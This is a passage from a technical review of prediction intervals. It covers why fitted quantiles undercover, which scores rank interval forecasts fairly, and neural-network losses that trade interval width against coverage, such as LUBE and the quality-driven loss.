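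*Getting more from your regression model* (Hofmeyr, 2022) estimates quantiles from any model that forecasts the mean, without fitting the quantiles themselves. The method finds past cases with a similar forecast and reads the quantiles off their outcomes, giving more weight to the closest cases. These quantiles can't cross. On most of 50 benchmark datasets, the method was more accurate than minimising the pinball loss. It fails where cases with the same mean have different amounts of noise. In the example with two noise levels, the mean is always 0, so the method would mix calm and noisy periods and return the fixed interval of ±3.85.

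### Why learned quantiles cover too little

A learned quantile nearly always has about the right share of observations below it in the data used to fit it. Koenker shows that when a linear quantile regression with p coefficients, including an intercept, is fitted to n observations, between τn − p and τn of them lie strictly below the fitted line. The count can vary within this range because the line can pass exactly through up to p observations. With 200 observations, three coefficients and τ = 0.95, between 187 and 190 observations must lie below the line, even if the model is poor.

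Estimated quantiles can be less accurate on new data than on the data used to fit them. Engle and Manganelli fitted their four specifications to 2,892 daily returns on General Motors, IBM and the S&P 500, and kept the next 500 days for testing. At the 5% level, between 4.7% and 5.1% of the returns used for fitting fell beyond the estimated quantile, compared with 4.6% to 7.4% on the test days. At the 1% level, the share on the test days ranged from 1.2% to 1.8% across the twelve combinations of specification and series, although these results are not independent because they come from only three series.

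Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, proved that some shortfall is inherent in the method, even when the model has the correct form. In their theorem the outcome is a linear function of d independent, normally distributed inputs plus noise that doesn't depend on them, and the forecaster fits a linear τ-quantile to n independent observations, with τ above one half. As n and d grow together with a small fixed ratio d/n, the coverage approaches approximately

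τ − (τ − ½) d/n

whatever the distribution of the noise, provided it is smooth. With τ = 0.9 and ten observations per input, d/n is 0.1 and the coverage is 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1, or 86%. More data help only if the number of inputs doesn't grow as fast.

Most of the undercoverage comes from errors in the slopes. Slightly wrong slopes make the fitted quantile too high for some inputs and too low for others. The effects on coverage don't cancel, because outcomes become rarer further from the centre of the distribution. Suppose the noise is standard normal, so the true 90% quantile is 1.28 above the mean. Where the fitted line is 0.5 too high, it covers 96.3% of outcomes, a gain of 6.3 points. Where it is 0.5 too low, it covers 78.3%, a loss of 11.7 points. If each happens half the time, average coverage is 87.3%. An error of this size is typical when d/n = 0.1.

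The estimated intercept can be too high or too low, depending on the noise. For normal noise it tends to be too low. The paper's formulas imply that the slopes account for about 3.3 of the four points lost in the 86% example, and the intercept for about 0.7.

Simulations agree with the theorem. Bai and colleagues found a close match with 100 inputs. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, fitted a 90% quantile to 300 observations. The miss rate was on target at 10% with one input, visibly higher with 15 or 30, and more than twice the target with 90, where the formula gives 22%.

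Bai and colleagues also compared linear models with neural networks on six real datasets, again at the 90% level. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 or 512 units. The table shows coverage on test data, averaged over eight runs.

| Dataset | Inputs | Training cases | Linear model | Network, 64 units | Network, 512 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime in communities | 100 | 1,599 | 88.6% | 76.5% | 63.1% |
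| Bike rentals | 18 | 8,708 | 89.6% | 88.8% | 87.7% |
| Pupils' achievement | 39 | 1,728 | 89.5% | 83.1% | 69.7% |
| Medical spending, survey 19 | 139 | 12,628 | 90.1% | 85.5% | 78.6% |
| Medical spending, survey 20 | 139 | 14,032 | 90.1% | 86.5% | 80.8% |
| Medical spending, survey 21 | 139 | 12,524 | 90.0% | 83.8% | 73.1% |

The linear models' coverage is close to 90% because most of the datasets have many observations per input. The larger network covers less than the smaller one on every dataset, and the gap is widest where training cases are few. When the researchers froze the larger network's hidden layers at their random starting values and trained only the last layer, coverage returned to between 87.9% and 89.6%. So the shortfall seems to come from the network's freedom to fit the training data rather than from its size. In the extreme case of a linear model with far more inputs than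 observations, Bai and colleagues prove that coverage falls to about 50%, whatever the target level, if the noise is symmetric. Such a model can pass through every training point, so a new outcome is as likely to be above the fitted value as below it.

For a linear model, the formula suggests fitting at a higher level than the coverage wanted. With d/n = 0.1, a fit at the 94.4% level covers about 90%. Gibbs and colleagues choose the level from the data instead, by checking how often a fit that leaves out one observation covers that observation. This would normally take n separate fits, but they show how to get all n results from a single fit. The adjustment alone works up to about d/n = 0.1. Beyond that, even a fit at a level close to 100% covers too little, so they also shrink the coefficients towards zero. In their simulations, the combination restored coverage at every ratio they tried.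 Another common correction shifts the ends of the interval using errors on held-out data.

The theorem applies to one end of an interval, but the miss rates of the two ends add up, because an outcome can't be both above the upper end and below the lower end unless the ends cross. With d/n = 0.1, a fitted 95% quantile covers about 90.5% of outcomes, and by symmetry about 9.5% fall below the fitted 5% quantile. The nominal 90% interval therefore covers only about 81%.

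Other limits are harder to get around. The theorem covers only linear models, so the results for neural networks are experimental. Bai and colleagues believe that the inputs need not be normal. They show that errors in the slopes also reduce coverage under some kinds of heteroskedastic noise, if the true quantile is linear and the intercept is known. But they assume independent observations throughout, and successive values of a time series are usually dependent.

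The formula can still indicate when overfitting is an unlikely explanation. Engle and Manganelli attribute one IBM model's 7.4% miss rate to overfitting. But that model has four parameters and 2,892 observations, so if the formula is even roughly right for such models, overfitting should add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the 5% rate. Chance could account for about one point over 500 days. A change in the behaviour of the share price is a more plausible reason for the rest. Engle and Manganelli give that explanation for the S&P 500, whose volatility jumped around the start of the test period.

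## Which score ranks interval forecasts fairly?

Coverage alone can't rank forecasters, because someone who knows nothing about the outcome can reach 90% by repeatedly issuing nine enormous intervals, which always contain the outcome, and then one empty interval, which never does. Width alone can't rank them either, because a forecaster who always gives a single point has the narrowest intervals possible.

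One way to rank interval forecasts is to use both coverage and width. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend the narrowest forecasts that are also calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, derive a similar rule for intervals: discard every forecaster whose coverage is below nominal, then choose the narrowest of the rest. But they consider it too harsh. When nominal coverage is 90%, a forecaster with 89% coverage loses to one with 90% coverage and intervals ten times as wide. If both fall short of 90%, which is common with quantile regression, the rule discards both and doesn't rank them.

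It can also rank the wrong method first if it checks only marginal coverage. In the earlier example with two noise levels, the intervals with the smallest average width would rank first, although they cover too few outcomes in noisy periods.

### The interval score

The interval score, which goes back to work by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972, adds a penalty for each miss to the width. For an interval from l to u and an outcome y, it is

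(u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y is below l

(u − l) if y is inside the interval

(u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y is above u

Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, 2/α is 20. Suppose one forecaster gives 21 to 25 gigawatts for tomorrow's peak demand and another gives 20 to 26. If demand is 24, they score 4 and 6. If demand is 25.5, the first forecaster scores 4 + 20 × 0.5 = 14 and the second still scores 6.

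The interval score is the sum of two pinball losses, multiplied by 2/α. The pinball loss of the lower end at level α/2 equals (α/2)(y − l), plus the distance l − y if the outcome is below l. The loss of the upper end at level 1 − α/2 equals (α/2)(u − y), plus the distance y − u if the outcome is above u. In the sum, y cancels from the first terms and leaves (α/2)(u − l) plus the distance of any miss. Multiplying by 2/α gives the interval score. Some papers double the pinball loss, so their multiplier is 1/α. The expected pinball loss at each level is smallest at the quantile of that level, so the best ends to report are the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles.

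In the example with two noise levels, the expected score has a simple formula. If the outcome is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the interval is ±c, the expected distance of a miss, counting hits as zero, is

2[σφ(c/σ) − c(1 − Φ(c/σ))]

where φ is the standard normal density. For the interval set to the noise level, c is 1.645σ and the expected distance is 0.0418σ. The penalty is 20 times that, or 0.84σ, and the width is 3.29σ, so the expected score is 4.13σ. This is 4.13 in calm periods and 12.38 in noisy ones, with an average of 8.25.

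The fixed interval of ±3.85 is 7.70 wide in every period. In calm periods its penalty is almost zero. In noisy periods the expected distance outside the interval is 0.283, which adds a penalty of 5.66 and gives a score of 13.36. Its average score is 10.53. The table also includes the intervals with the smallest average width. All three forecasters have 90% marginal coverage.

| Intervals | Score, calm | Score, noisy | Average width | Average penalty | Average score |
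|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to the noise level | 4.13 | 12.38 | 6.58 | 1.67 | 8.25 |
| Narrowest on average | 4.39 | 12.77 | 6.27 | 2.31 | 8.58 |
| Fixed | 7.70 | 13.36 | 7.70 | 2.83 | 10.53 |

The intervals set to the noise level necessarily have the best score in each kind of period, because their ends are the true 5% and 95% quantiles there. The narrowest intervals reduce width by 0.31 but add 0.64 in penalties, mostly in noisy periods.

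### Which intervals have a consistent score

A score is consistent for a type of interval if, whatever the true distribution, no other forecast has a lower expected score than the true interval of that type. It is strictly consistent if every wrong interval has a higher expected score. A type of interval is elicitable if a strictly consistent score exists for it. Without one, a forecaster may improve their expected score by reporting an interval other than the one they believe is correct.

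The equal-tailed interval is elicitable because quantiles are. It has many consistent scores, since applying any increasing function to the ends and the outcome before computing the pinball losses gives another one. For example, the interval score of log sales is consistent for the equal-tailed interval of sales. Its penalty for a miss depends on the ratio of the outcome to the nearer end, so a given percentage error adds the same penalty for a small shop as for a large one.

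Brehmer and Gneiting show that any consistent score meeting a few natural requirements ranks forecasts exactly as the interval score does. The score must be symmetric, meaning that it stays the same when the interval and the outcome both reverse sign, so it penalizes a miss above the interval as much as an equal miss below it. It must also either stay the same when the interval and the outcome shift by the same constant or rescale in proportion when the units change. The second alternative also needs a smoothness condition.

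The score also works for counts, where coverage can mislead. In the earlier example of a variable with values from 0 to 3, the four equal-tailed 80% intervals differ in coverage, but all have an expected interval score of 3. The interval [1, 2] has width 1 and an expected penalty of 2, while [0, 3] has width 3 and no penalty.

When the distribution is skewed, it matters which 90% interval a forecaster reports. Askanazi and colleagues consider an evaluator who receives two long series of 90% intervals and does not know how the forecasters chose the endpoints. They want a loss that is lowest for the shortest interval with correct coverage and that can be computed without knowing the true distribution. None of the common approaches they examine meets both requirements. For example, losses that trade width against coverage need a weight that depends on the unknown distribution.

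The interval score also fails the test used by Askanazi and colleagues. For a skewed distribution on the range 0 to 1, they compare two nominal 75% intervals. The first is the shortest interval with 75% coverage and is 0.13 wide. The second is 0.19 wide and covers only 70%, but its ends are close to those of the equal-tailed interval. The expected scores are 0.29 for the first and 0.26 for the second, so the wider interval with the wrong coverage gets the better (lower) score. They attribute this to a mismatch of aims, because the first forecaster aimed for the shortest interval while the score measures distance from two particular quantiles. An evaluator can avoid the mismatch by asking for equal-tailed intervals in advance.

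### Why the shortest interval has no consistent score

Askanazi and colleagues left open whether another score might work for the shortest interval. Brehmer and Gneiting proved that none does. Their proof uses the fact that an interval's expected score under a mixture of two distributions is the weighted average of its expected scores under each, while the shortest interval can change abruptly when even a little of the second distribution is mixed in.

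Suppose a repair firm has two engineers. The first finishes 90% of jobs within one hour and the second finishes 90% within two hours, with times spread evenly over those ranges. Each engineer's other jobs take between two and five hours. The shortest 90% interval is 0 to 1 hour for the first engineer and 0 to 2 hours for the second. A customer who doesn't know which engineer will come faces a mixture of the two distributions. If there is any chance of getting the second engineer, the range from 0 to 1 hour covers less than 90% of the mixture, and the shortest 90% interval is 0 to 2 hours.

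Suppose a strictly consistent score exists. For the first engineer, the interval from 0 to 1 must have a lower expected score than the interval from 0 to 2. If the chance of the second engineer is small enough, the weighted average of the two engineers' expected scores is still lower for 0 to 1. But the correct interval is then 0 to 2, so the score is not consistent.

This example uses distributions with flat steps, which are rare in practice. Brehmer and Gneiting extend the result to counts whose distribution has a single peak, to many continuous distributions with gaps in their range, and to mixtures of these. They leave open whether it holds for densities that are positive everywhere, including mixtures of normal distributions, so it may not hold for some common models.

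It is also impossible for a score to give its best expected value to every interval with exactly 90% coverage and to no others. Suppose tomorrow's temperature in one town is between 0 and 10 degrees with probability 5%, between 10 and 20 with probability 85%, and between 20 and 30 with probability 10%. In another town the probabilities are 15%, 75% and 10%. The range from 0 to 20 covers 90% in both towns. The range from 10 to 30 covers 95% in the first and 85% in the second, so its expected score must be worse in both. It must also be worse under an equal mixture of the two distributions, where each range's expected score is the average of its scores in the two towns. But both ranges cover exactly 90% under that mixture, so their expected scores should be equal.

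In *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals*, Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues (2020) found that a consistent score exists if the forecaster reports the whole collection of intervals with at least 90% coverage. Each listed interval earns 0.1 if it contains the outcome and loses 0.9 if it doesn't, and the score is a weighted total of these amounts. Listing an interval therefore raises the expected score only if its true coverage is above 90%. They also proved that, under mild conditions, a property with a consistent score for the whole collection cannot have one for a single member that the forecaster chooses freely. Few users would want such a list, so the result mainly explains why an evaluator must say which interval to report.

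Scoring is easier when the evaluator fixes the width of the intervals instead of their coverage. If every forecaster must give an interval two degrees wide, counting the outcomes that fall inside is a consistent score for the interval most likely to contain the outcome. Brehmer and Gneiting show that it is essentially the only consistent score.

### Many levels and many series

A single 90% interval shows little about the middle of the forecast distribution. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of American deaths and hospital admissions, therefore asked teams for a median and eleven intervals, at levels from 10% to 98%. Bracher, Ray and colleagues, in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain the weighted interval score that the hub used. With median m and K intervals, it is

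[½|y − m| + (α₁/2)IS₁ + … + (α_K/2)IS_K] / (K + ½)

where IS₁ to IS_K are the interval scores. The weights α/2 cancel the multipliers 2/α, so the result is twice the average pinball loss of all 2K + 1 quantiles. It has the units of the outcome, and with no intervals it reduces to the absolute error of the median. With many evenly spaced levels it approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a standard score for full distributions.

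The weighted interval score depends on how far the forecast is from the outcome, while the logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecast gave to that outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of the number of hospital beds needed, one with mean 60 and standard deviation 31, the other with mean 80 and standard deviation 27. If 190 beds are needed, the first forecast has the better logarithmic score because its upper tail is heavier. The second has the better weighted interval score, 87.8 against 103.9, because its quantiles are closer to 190. They suggest the logarithmic score may suit cases where a single badly misguided forecast has severe consequences.

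When scores are averaged over many series, a series measured in millions outweighs one measured in tens. Bracher and colleagues accept this for epidemics, where forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalised more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. Forecasting competitions cover unrelated series, so they usually rescale the scores. The M4 competition of 2018 used the mean scaled interval score, which divides a method's average interval score on each series by the average absolute change between past values one season apart. The organiser, MOFC, ranked the intervals on this score and also published how far each method's coverage was from 95%, according to its page *M4 competition*. The M5 competition on retail sales divided pinball losses at nine quantiles by the average absolute change between consecutive values. A product that rarely sells has a small average change, so this scaling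 can give it too much influence.

Some evaluators avoid scaling by ranking the methods on each series and averaging the ranks. Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026), in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, show how this can favour intervals that are too narrow. They drew outcomes from a standard normal distribution and compared the true model with one whose standard deviation was 0.85. With 28 outcomes per series, the wrong model scored better for the 99% quantile on 58% of series, although the true model had the better average score. In about half of such series, no outcome exceeds either model's quantile, so the wrong model's lower quantile scores better. The true model's better average comes from the few series with extreme outcomes, where it scores much better, but ranks ignore the size of the difference. With 100 outcomes per series, the average ranks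 also favoured the true model. Win rates and medians can mislead in the same way. Corani and colleagues recommend the mean scaled score, which chose the same model in their tests on real demand data whichever scaling factor they used.

### Calibration and accuracy in one number

One objection to the interval score is that it mixes calibration with accuracy. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) compares intervals built from the absolute size of forecast errors with intervals built from signed errors. The scores are mostly similar, but the second method's coverage is often well below nominal, so a user who needs nominal coverage couldn't choose between the methods by their scores alone.

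The score is meant to combine coverage and width, because coverage can improve while forecasts get worse. Bracher and colleagues compare two methods over the 2016/17 American flu season. The 80% intervals of a seasonal ARIMA model covered 88% of outcomes, and those of a method based on similar past weeks covered 100%, so the ARIMA model's coverage was closer to the target. But the two methods' intervals were about equally wide, and the ARIMA model's missed more often, so its average weighted interval score was worse, at 0.35 against 0.25.

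An evaluator can also split the score into parts. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (Allen, Burnello and Ziegel, 2025) does this to check calibration in particular situations. The evaluator replaces each interval with the best one for the cases in which the forecaster issued it, and measures how far the score falls. In the example with two noise levels, the score of the narrowest intervals falls from 8.58 to 8.25, so 0.33 of it is due to miscalibration. The fixed interval's score doesn't improve, because ±3.85 is already the best single interval for all periods together. It is 2.28 worse than the best score entirely because the interval doesn't vary with the noise level.

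Milanesi, Capelletti and colleagues (2026), in *An Interval-Score ROC Curve for Assessment, Calibration and Ensembling of Probabilistic Forecasts*, object that any single score hides the trade-off between width and misses. They plot the average width against the average distance of a miss as the forecaster makes the intervals tighter or looser. No method can have a point below and to the left of the curve for the true distribution. In the example, the fixed interval has a larger average width and a larger average miss distance than the interval set to the noise level, so it scores worse under any penalty. The narrowest intervals would score best if the penalty per unit of miss distance were less than about 9.7, instead of 20.

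A more serious limit is that consistency guarantees only that the true interval ranks first. It doesn't determine how two wrong intervals rank. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, proved that a forecast that is too narrow by some factor always has a better expected CRPS than one that is too wide by the same factor. The weighted interval score approximates the CRPS, so it probably shares this tendency. For a single interval, the level determines which error scores better. With standard normal outcomes, a 90% interval at half the correct width covers only 59% of outcomes but scores better than one at twice the correct width, which covers 99.9% (6.27 against 6.58). For a 95% interval, the wider one scores better (7.84 against 8.88).

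## What happens when a model is trained on width and coverage together?

Forecasters who judge intervals by their average width and coverage can also train a model on those two quantities, without specifying a distribution or choosing quantiles. In *Lower Upper Bound Estimation Method for Construction of Neural Network-Based Prediction Intervals*, Khosravi, Nahavandi and colleagues (2011) gave a neural network two outputs, one for each end of the interval. They chose its weights to minimise a single criterion that combines width and coverage. The method is known as LUBE.

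Write W for the average width on the training data, P for the coverage there, and R for the range of the outcomes. The criterion is

(W / R) × [1 + γ exp(η(1 − α − P))]

where γ is 1 if coverage is below nominal and 0 otherwise, and η is a constant that the forecaster chooses. Suppose the target is 90% and η is 50. At 90% coverage the bracket is 1, so only the width counts. At 89% it is 2.6, and at 85% it is 13.2. Khosravi and colleagues reported that LUBE was simpler, faster and more reliable than three traditional methods on ten regression problems. Engineers have since used it to forecast electricity demand, wind speed and landslides.

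### Two defects of the criterion

Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This fails with LUBE because coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. Moving an interval's endpoint slightly rarely takes it past an outcome, so the gradient of coverage is zero almost everywhere. Only the width provides a gradient, and following it shrinks the intervals. Khosravi and colleagues therefore used simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck. Others used genetic algorithms or particle swarms. *Uncertainty Quantification in SVM prediction* (2025) notes that these searches don't always find good intervals.

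The second defect comes from multiplying the width by the penalty. If every interval has zero width, the criterion is zero, its lowest possible value, no matter how low the coverage is. Pearce, Zaki and colleagues (2018), in *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning*, found that networks occasionally produced such intervals. Ozek, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Neural-Network Based Pain Intensity Estimation*, describe several repairs. Khosravi and co-authors later added the two terms instead of multiplying them, and other researchers treated width and coverage as separate objectives.

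Khosravi and co-authors also used the criterion to compare forecasting methods. Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”*, showed that it can rank useless intervals above perfect ones. In their example, outcomes lie between 0 and 1 with density 12(x − ½)², so values near the extremes are the most likely. The true equal-tailed 90% interval runs from 0.017 to 0.983, and its criterion value equals its width, 0.966 (without the division by R). A second forecaster uses the trick described earlier, issuing the full range from 0 to 1 nine times in ten and an empty interval otherwise. These intervals have the same coverage but an average width of only 0.9, so they score better than the true interval.

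The trick depends on the shape of this density. With a normal distribution, each extra unit of width adds less coverage than the one before, so mixing wide and empty intervals gives a larger average width than using a single interval throughout for the same coverage. But Pinson and Tastu are right that a comparison doesn't establish which method is better if perfect intervals can lose on its criterion. They recommended scores such as Winkler's interval score.

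Wan, Xu and colleagues (2014) also commented on the wind-power work in *Discussion of “Combined Nonparametric Prediction Intervals for Wind Power Generation”*. Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014) replied to both comments in *Closure to the Discussion*, where they analysed how the criterion had affected their published intervals and discussed other ways to build and evaluate intervals. Researchers still report the criterion. For example, *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives it alongside width and coverage.

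### The quality-driven loss

Pearce and colleagues kept the aim of narrow intervals with enough coverage but changed the loss. They compute it on a batch of n cases, a random subset of the training data used for one step of gradient descent:

W_c + λ × n / (α(1 − α)) × max(0, 1 − α − P)²

W_c is the average width of only the intervals that contain their outcome, so shrinking an interval that misses does not reduce the loss. The constant λ sets the weight of coverage relative to width.

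The second term comes from a likelihood. If each interval independently contains its outcome with probability 1 − α, the number of hits in the batch is binomial, with mean n(1 − α) and variance nα(1 − α). For batches of more than about 50 cases, this distribution is close to normal. The negative logarithm of the normal density grows with the squared difference between the actual and expected number of hits, divided by the variance. With 85 hits out of 100 and a 90% target, this ratio is 5²/9, or 2.8. With 850 out of 1,000 it is 28, because the same hit rate in a larger batch is stronger evidence of a real shortfall. Pearce and colleagues penalise coverage only when it falls below the target.

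The coverage P is still a count, so they replace each hit or miss with a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 as an outcome crosses into the interval. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, an outcome 0.01 inside an end counts as 0.83 of a hit under their default setting, and one 0.01 outside counts as 0.17. At a distance of 0.05 the value is almost exactly 1 or 0, so only outcomes very close to an end affect the gradient of coverage. *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which applied the loss to a heat-transfer problem, warns that the gradient can become too small for the network to learn.

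The squared penalty has zero slope at the target coverage, so with very large batches the loss is lowest slightly below that target. In small batches, coverage can fall short by chance even when the intervals are right, and the resulting penalties push coverage up. Pearce and colleagues found that adjusting λ gave some control over coverage.

To allow for uncertainty about the network's weights, Pearce and colleagues used an ensemble. They averaged the networks' upper ends and added 1.96 times their standard deviation, then averaged the lower ends and subtracted 1.96 times theirs. If three networks give upper ends of 10, 11 and 12, the combined upper end is 12.96. This tends to make intervals wider than necessary because it adds the uncertainty about the weights in full to the noise in the data, whereas independent errors partly cancel.

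### The 2018 benchmark

Pearce and colleagues tested 95% intervals on ten public regression datasets, with five networks in each ensemble. They compared their method with an ensemble of networks that output a mean and a variance, which was the leading method on these datasets at the time. The table shows results for five of the datasets, with widths in standard deviations of the outcome.

| Dataset | Coverage, mean and variance | Coverage, quality-driven | Width, mean and variance | Width, quality-driven |
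|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 96% | 95% | 2.69 | 2.27 |
| Song year | 96% | 96% | 2.91 | 2.48 |
| Yacht | 98% | 96% | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Kin8nm (simulated) | 97% | 96% | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| Boston | 89% | 92% | 0.87 | 1.16 |

They report that the quality-driven intervals were 11.6% narrower on average across eight of the ten datasets. The average excludes the other two, including Boston, because the quality-driven intervals had higher coverage there but were wider. Without the yacht data, where the reduction was 43%, the average is 7%. Some of the gain also comes from the other method covering more than 95%. The quality-driven ensemble had the lower loss on nine of the ten datasets, but it had been trained on that loss. It also needed two to ten times as many passes through the data.

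The improvement over LUBE probably comes more from gradient descent than from the quality-driven loss. In simulations, Pearce and colleagues also trained networks on a smoothed LUBE criterion, and the results were comparable. Ozek and colleagues estimated pain intensity from the skin conductance of 87 people, and their quality-driven intervals were 8% to 22% narrower than LUBE intervals, depending on the coverage level. But they trained LUBE with a genetic algorithm, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the training method.

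### What the narrowest intervals look like

If training works perfectly, the model finds the narrowest intervals with 90% coverage overall. In the earlier example with two noise levels, these are ±2.04 in calm periods, with 96% coverage, and ±4.22 in noisy ones, with 84% coverage.

To see why, start from the intervals that cover 90% in both kinds of period, ±1.645 and ±4.93. The probability density of the outcome at the ends is 0.103 in calm periods and 0.034 in noisy ones. Widening a calm interval slightly therefore adds three times as much coverage as narrowing a noisy interval by the same amount removes. The forecaster can keep moving width from noisy periods to calm ones and gain coverage, or keep coverage at 90% and reduce the average width. The gain stops when the densities at the ends are equal. With z₁ and z₂ for the half-widths in standard deviations, this requires

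φ(z₁) = φ(z₂) / 3

which is the same as z₁² − z₂² = 2 log 3. Together with 90% average coverage, it gives z₁ = 2.04 and z₂ = 1.41, and the density at all four ends is 0.049.

Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2022), in *Prediction intervals with controlled length in the heteroscedastic Gaussian regression*, prove the general rule for normal noise. They fix the average width and minimise the miss rate, which leads to the same intervals. The best interval contains every value whose density, given the inputs, exceeds a threshold k that is the same for all cases. Its half-width is

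σ √(2 log(1 / (√(2π) k σ)))

*Empirical Bayes Estimation and Inference via Smooth Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood* (2026) derives the same difference for intervals that estimate unknown parameters, with a single threshold for marginal coverage and one that varies with the data for conditional coverage. *Quantile-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) includes a theorem stating that the narrowest intervals have equal coverage everywhere. This cannot hold in general, because in the example, intervals with equal coverage average 6.58 in width, compared with 6.27 for the narrowest intervals.

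With k = 0.049, the formula gives the widest interval when the standard deviation is 4.9, and that interval covers only 68% of outcomes. As noise increases further, the interval narrows, and it disappears at a standard deviation of about 8.1. A rare period of extreme turbulence would get no interval, much as happens one time in ten in Pinson and Tastu's example.

The imbalance is also worse when noisy periods are less common. The table shows coverage for the narrowest intervals that have 90% coverage overall, with the standard deviations still at 1 and 3. The last column gives the fixed interval for comparison.

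| Share of noisy periods | Narrowest, calm periods | Narrowest, noisy periods | Fixed interval, noisy periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 84% | 80% |
| 20% | 94% | 75% | 57% |
| 10% | 92% | 68% | 48% |
| 5% | 91% | 62% | 45% |

The effect is smaller when the noise levels differ less. In an example in *CLEAR* with standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a 95% target, the narrowest intervals cover 97% of outcomes at the lower noise level and 93% at the higher one. They are only 1.5% narrower on average than intervals with equal coverage at both levels.

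The quality-driven loss leads to nearly the same result because its penalty depends on the coverage of the whole batch, where extra hits in calm periods make up for misses in noisy ones. Counting only the widths of intervals that contain their outcome makes the imbalance slightly larger, with 96.2% coverage in calm periods and 83.8% in noisy ones, since a wide interval that misses drops out of the average. An actual network may not reach this optimum. Pearce and colleagues report only average coverage in their main benchmark results, so we can't tell from those results how close their networks came.

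### Width minimisation with a guarantee

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Prediction Intervals for Regression*, minimise the average width on the training data, subject to coverage there of at least 1 − α + t. The margin t offsets the usual drop in coverage on new data. They prove that, for independent observations and models of limited complexity, a suitable margin gives true coverage of at least 1 − α with high probability. The average width then exceeds the smallest possible for that type of model by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The theorem covers regression trees and neural networks, among other models.

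In practice, several candidate models are trained with different trade-offs between width and coverage, and each is checked on held-out data. The chosen model has the narrowest intervals among those whose held-out coverage exceeds the target by a margin based on the standard error of that coverage. With 1,000 held-out cases, a 95% target and 90% confidence, a single candidate needs held-out coverage of about 95.8%. With ten unrelated candidates, each would need about 96.4%, because it is more likely that at least one reaches the target by luck.

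The experiments used 95% intervals on three simulated and five real datasets and measured how often coverage on new data reached 95% in repeated trials. The target was 90% of trials. Choosing the model with the narrowest intervals without a margin missed this target on every dataset. With the margin, one of the two versions met it on all eight. The candidates came from networks trained on squared width plus a multiple of the squared distance of each missed point from its interval, because coverage itself has no usable gradient.

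The guarantee applies only to marginal coverage, which Chen and colleagues chose because it is easier to measure and achieve. The guarantee therefore doesn't prevent low coverage in noisy periods. If the model is flexible enough to adapt to the noise, its coverage gets closer to 96% and 84% as its intervals get closer to the smallest possible width.

### Losses that treat each case separately

Pinball losses avoid this problem because they are sums over cases, with no term that lets one case compensate for another. Two recent losses keep this property while learning both ends together. Pouplin, Jeffares and colleagues (2024), in *Relaxed Quantile Regression*, multiply the outcome's distances from the two ends:

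κ = (y − a)(y − b)

This product, κ, is negative if the outcome y lies between the ends a and b, and positive if it lies outside. For a 90% interval, the loss is 0.9κ when y is outside and 0.1|κ| when it is inside. They prove that the interval with the lowest expected loss has exactly the nominal coverage for each value of the inputs. They also note that it is unclear whether the quality-driven loss has any such guarantee.

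The loss was meant to give narrower intervals than quantile regression when the distribution is skewed, but it doesn't do this on its own. Setting its derivatives to zero shows that, at the minimum, the outcomes inside the interval have the same mean as those outside. For the earlier exponential waiting times, this interval runs from about 0.8 to 39 minutes, which is wider than the equal-tailed interval of 0.5 to 30. Pouplin and colleagues therefore add a term that favours narrow intervals. This term lowers coverage, so the forecaster has to aim for a higher level than the one wanted.

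Anand, Bandyopadhyay and Chandra (2024) object in *Tube Loss* that multiplying two errors makes the loss sensitive to outliers. When they added 2% extreme values to a simulated dataset, the two ends of the relaxed interval crossed. For a 90% interval, their loss for an outcome outside the interval is 0.9 times its distance from the nearer end. For an outcome inside, the loss is 0.1 times its distance from the upper end if it is above a dividing line, and from the lower end if it is below. The line is normally halfway between the ends. When the loss is minimized, 10% of the outcomes above the line are above the interval, and 10% of those below the line are below the interval, so coverage is 90%.

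Anand and colleagues prove this only for average coverage. But in the example with two noise levels, a flexible model minimises the loss separately in each kind of period and gives the intervals ±1.645 and ±4.93. They also allow a penalty of δ per unit of width. In this example, the penalty reduces coverage by 2δ in both calm and noisy periods, so δ = 0.01 gives 88% coverage.

Forecasters can move the dividing line to get narrower intervals for skewed data. In a simulation with skewed noise, moving it from the midpoint to a tenth of the interval's width above the lower end reduced the width by 22% with little change in coverage. When the line is off the midpoint, the loss jumps there. Anand and colleagues say this caused no problems in training, but gradient descent ignores the jump, so the intervals it finds don't have the lowest loss. Suppose outcomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the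 target is 80%, and the line is 30% of the way up the interval. Gradient descent leads to the interval from 0.06 to 0.86, which covers 80% of outcomes and has an expected loss of 0.0464. The interval from 0.10 to 0.88 covers only 78% but has a lower loss, 0.0450.

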